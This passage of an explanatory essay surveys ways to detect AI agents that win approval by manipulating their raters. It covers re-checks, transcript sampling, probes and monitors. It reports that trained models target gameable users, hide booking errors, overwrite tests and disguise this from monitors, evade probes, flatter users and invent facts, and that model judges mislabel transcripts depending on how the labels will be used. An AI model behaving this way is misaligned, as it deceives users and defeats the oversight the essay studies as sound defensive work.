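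Random assignment without the inspector could mislead the managers, because an agent that teaches people to close the cold-room door also lowers the number of crates they log as spoiled. Staff may also pass the false rule on to people who never interacted with the agent. The two groups will then look alike, and the managers will wrongly clear the agent. Putting the groups in separate warehouses would reduce this second problem.

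### Asking other raters, or asking again later

The same approach works for ratings if someone can separate the work from the agent's account of it. For a coding agent, a second reviewer could get the program and a thorough set of tests, but not the agent's summary. If the second reviewer rejects many programs that the first approved, the agent's messages may have influenced the first reviewer.

A chatbot's answer is both the work being rated and the means of persuasion, so even a rater who never spoke to the chatbot can be misled by it. Developers could list the factual claims in an answer and have someone check each one without reading the rest. That would expose invented evidence but miss an answer that misleads with true statements.

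Overseers can also ask the same person again later, when the influence may have faded or the consequences may have become visible. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, only the second rating exposed the chatbot that gave worse advice. A large fall between ratings is a warning sign. A stable rating is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because someone the agent has permanently changed may still be grateful months later, and people who were badly served may have left without answering the second survey.

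These evaluators are useful only while their verdicts aren't used to train or select models. If a company releases whichever model the second raters prefer, it is selecting models for their ability to please those raters. The company could keep some raters solely for measurement and replace them from time to time, though new raters will share many of the old ones' weaknesses.

### Why averages hide harm to a few people

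Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable, 90% of their conversations are harmful, and everyone else gets good answers. Then 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, so an average over all users will barely change.

Reading random transcripts works better than watching the average. If 1.8% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 165 random transcripts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, since the chance of drawing none is 0.982^165, or about 5%.

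Drawing it is not the same as recognising it. If a reviewer recognises only one harmful conversation in three, the share that they can find falls to 0.6%, and they need to read three times as many:

| Share of users who are gameable | Harmful conversations the reviewer recognises | Transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | all | about 165 |
| 2% | one in three | about 500 |
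| 0.1% | all | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | one in three | about 10,000 |

Reviewers also need the information that was hidden from the user. If they can't see the booking tool's error message, a false claim that a booking succeeded looks like good service.

A reviewer who finds one bad conversation in 165 might also dismiss it as an isolated mistake. To test for targeting, developers could send the model the same message many times with different user profiles and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues did this on a small scale with the two versions of Mateo, the man who had shouted at his sous chef. But it is hard to know which details to vary. A tester might well think of gullibility but probably not of favourite colours, which the model also learned to use.

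### What benchmarks and filters missed

Williams and colleagues checked whether standard tests would have exposed the models they had trained on simulated users' ratings. In one test, the models answered 1,070 quiz questions, sometimes after being told what the user believed the answer to be. In another, they gave feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, sometimes after being told that the user liked or had written the work. A third test measured how often the models completed sentences in a toxic way.

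The scores often barely changed, even for models trained in settings where every user was gameable. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, the difference disappeared. This makes sense because a quiz question gives the model no sign that it is talking to someone who will reward encouragement to gamble or steal.

Extra safety training made the benchmarks even less useful. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

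The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations before training the model on them. They had GPT-4o-mini veto conversations it classified as harmful, using a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale with a low threshold for a veto. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

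The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, the judge recognised most of the overt harm, and the conversations it let through were much milder, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge struggled to recognise this subtler steering, even though it could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

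That result suggests that putting a detector into the training loop is risky, because the model may learn whatever form of influence the detector overlooks. Williams and colleagues conclude that model judges can detect overt feedback gaming, but only if developers test the trained model on the kinds of conversation used in training. Outsiders who don't have those conversations may never trigger the behaviour.

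### Searching the model for what it knows

A model that can predict when people will approve its work may also contain information about whether the work deserves approval. The problem of extracting such information is called eliciting latent knowledge, which *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes as recovering a model's internal knowledge when its outputs can't be trusted to reveal it.

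Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned part of this problem into a test. Measurement tampering means altering several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. Their method works like this:

1. Researchers collect trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right.
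2. They collect harder, untrusted examples, in which some measurements may be false but nobody knows which.
3. They train a model to predict the measurements in both sets.
4. They use the model's internal activity to separate real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement looks good but the task has failed.

One of the four datasets is based on an older thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. Each example is a short program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements record the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the printed text. All three measurements then match those of a vault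 with a diamond in it.

Several of the detection techniques use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. One technique trains the probe on cases where the measurements disagree. For example, if the shine and hardness are right but the word "Diamond" is missing, something like tampering has probably happened. The hope is that a probe trained to recognise failed tampering will also recognise successful tampering, where the measurements all agree.

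The dataset closest to tampering through people consists of stories about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a fake bank website and a convincing email. GPT-4 predicted both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

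The probe for failed tampering did best on these stories, but still far worse than a probe trained on the correct answers, which was almost perfect. Some simpler methods tended to rate fake successes as more genuine than real ones. A model can evidently learn to tell the two apart when it has the answers, but it is hard to get it to do so when the overseers don't have them. On a third dataset, which asked whether programs that passed their tests were really correct, no technique came close to matching a probe trained on the correct answers.

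Later work has had similarly mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that flag internal activity that is unusual compared with trusted examples. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained names like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained names like "Bob". The detectors had to identify when a model was using the faulty rule, on questions harder than those in the trusted examples. Some did this very well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked on every model and task.

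*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also found a weakness in the original version of this test, which used one name for each behaviour. With 16 names for each, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. The detectors had probably been recognising the name "Alice" instead of sound reasoning. The paper adds that researchers had tested earlier techniques on models that weren't built to resist them, so those results may be too optimistic.

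### When the sensor is a person

It is unclear whether these methods would work on an agent that influences real people. In Roger and colleagues' stories, GPT-4's predictions served as the auditor, and the stories usually spelled out the AI's plan. An agent that wins approval with a friendly tone and a few well-chosen facts may have no such plan.

The method also needs trusted examples, which are easier to get for some signals than for others. In the warehouse, an inspector can open crates to find out which log entries are right. For a recommender, the trusted examples would have to show what people wanted before anything influenced them, and nobody can measure that directly.

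Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of corruption than disagreement between sensors. If two of three inspectors approve a crate and the third rejects it, the agent may have persuaded two of them, or the crate may just be borderline. Influence can also spread from one person to another. If the agent convinces a supervisor, who then trains the whole staff, everyone will make the same mistake and the measurements will agree.

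Finally, there may be no relevant knowledge to find. The simulated robot hand, for example, needed no information about its evaluators' beliefs. The therapy chatbot is a more hopeful case because it recommended drugs to some users but still answered that recommending substance use is never excusable. A probe might find that conflict. For now, the method looks more promising when people record facts than when they judge quality or express their tastes.

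### Monitors that read messages and reasoning

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks an agent's messages, actions or written reasoning. Its main advantage is that it can read everything. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. If 1,800 out of 100,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag 1,440 of those and 4,910 harmless ones. A person would then need to read only about 12 flagged transcripts, instead of 165 random ones, for a 95% chance of finding a harmful conversation. They should still read some unflagged transcripts, because the 360 harmful conversations that the monitor missed may be the subtlest.

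Monitors work best when misconduct leaves an obvious trace. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described how an AI tool had searched the center's old test transcripts for cheating. The tool found agents that looked up answers online, switched off checks or crashed a server instead of breaking into it as intended. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of the transcripts, depending on the test and the method, and these figures are lower bounds. In all of the listed cases, the agents gamed the test directly rather than by influencing a person.

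Influence on people is harder to score. Lynch and colleagues say they have no reliable automated judge for the coaching in their whistleblowing simulation, because each disclosure and emotional appeal in it is reasonable on its own. A monitor that rates one message at a time would probably approve all of them. To detect the coaching, a monitor would need to follow the whole exchange, including how the person's position changed and what the agent knew but left out.

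An agent's written reasoning can help a monitor, but the monitor shouldn't accept it without checking. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote web agents' reasoning without changing the agents' actions, and this raised model judges' false approval rate by up to 90%.

Wong and colleagues studied what happens when a monitor's verdict affects training. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, it could overwrite the tests. In the medical task, it got half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it could make a biography look more detailed by inventing facts. They then added a monitor, either a probe or a larger model, and penalised the answers it flagged.

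A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. In the coding task, the model learned to make cheating look legitimate. Among answers that overwrote the tests, 5% had an explanation after the code when there was no monitor, compared with 29% when the monitor was a model judge. The share that printed lists of test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. These additions might well reassure a human reviewer too. Simulated monitors that made random errors 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit.

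The tricks also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges. To be a good evaluator, a held-out judge must therefore also have different weaknesses from the judge the agent learned to fool.

Wong and colleagues reduced sycophancy in the medical task by making the monitor flag more answers, replacing some hard questions with easier ones, and using a more capable judge. Sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing with wrong diagnoses, with no loss of accuracy. When they used a probe, they discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them, because the model had learned under penalties to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer reacted. This reduced sycophancy to the same level but slightly lowered accuracy. The improved probe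 did little to stop invented facts in the biographies. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed the gaming without affecting performance. They tested only one small model, and they knew in advance what the loopholes were.

A model judge can also give a wrong verdict because of how people will use that verdict. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. They also told the judges that developers would use any transcript labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly chose "compliant" in 74.4% of its calls. When it was told instead that the "compliant" transcripts would be used this way, the figure fell to 3.3% on the same transcripts.

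A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline each greatly reduced these errors, though Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls with the option to decline. The researchers chose transcripts about surveillance and AI welfare, on which Claude models often take a moral stand, so the rates would probably be lower for routine monitoring. Still, companies would be wise not to tell a judge what its labels are for, and to have people review the cases it declines.

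### Assessors inside an AI company

Many of these checks require the training conversations, the model's internals or the original ratings, which companies rarely share. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots. In late 2026, Anthropic began letting some outsiders work much more closely with it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic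 can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

Outsiders had less freedom in earlier reviews. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

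Evaluators with closer access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

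That assessment wasn't about corrupted feedback, so it doesn't show how well embedded assessors would detect it. If their agreement covers the training data, they could run the check that Williams and colleagues recommend, which is to test a model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. But assessors are people too, and if they ask a company's own AI agents to search its records or summarise its transcripts, those agents can influence what they find. They would do better to draw their own random samples and read the originals.

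### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-check of a random sample | Records that don't match the facts | The cause of the error, and anything that has no independent fact to check | An inspector's time |
| Raters who never met the agent | Approval won by the agent's messages instead of its work | Weaknesses that raters share, and persuasion within the work itself | A second set of ratings |
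| Delayed re-rating | Influence that fades and harm that appears later | Lasting changes in a person, and people who don't reply | Weeks or months of waiting |
| Randomised contact with the agent | Whether the agent changed what people report | Whether the change was bad (without a re-check), and influence that spreads between groups | Some people must work without the agent |
| Random transcripts | Overt harm, even to a small group | Very rare harm and subtle steering | Hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and some loss of users' privacy |
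| Standard benchmarks | A general tendency to flatter or offend | Behaviour that only certain users trigger | Low |
| Probes of internal activity | Some false successes that look perfect from outside | Influence that the model doesn't represent as false success | Access to the model, and a set of trusted examples |
| Model monitors | Overt lies and harm, across every conversation | Slow coaching, and tricks learned during training | Computing time, and people to review what they flag |
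| Embedded assessors | Problems visible only in a company's internal data | Anything the company doesn't show them | Scarce experts, and a company willing to share its secrets |
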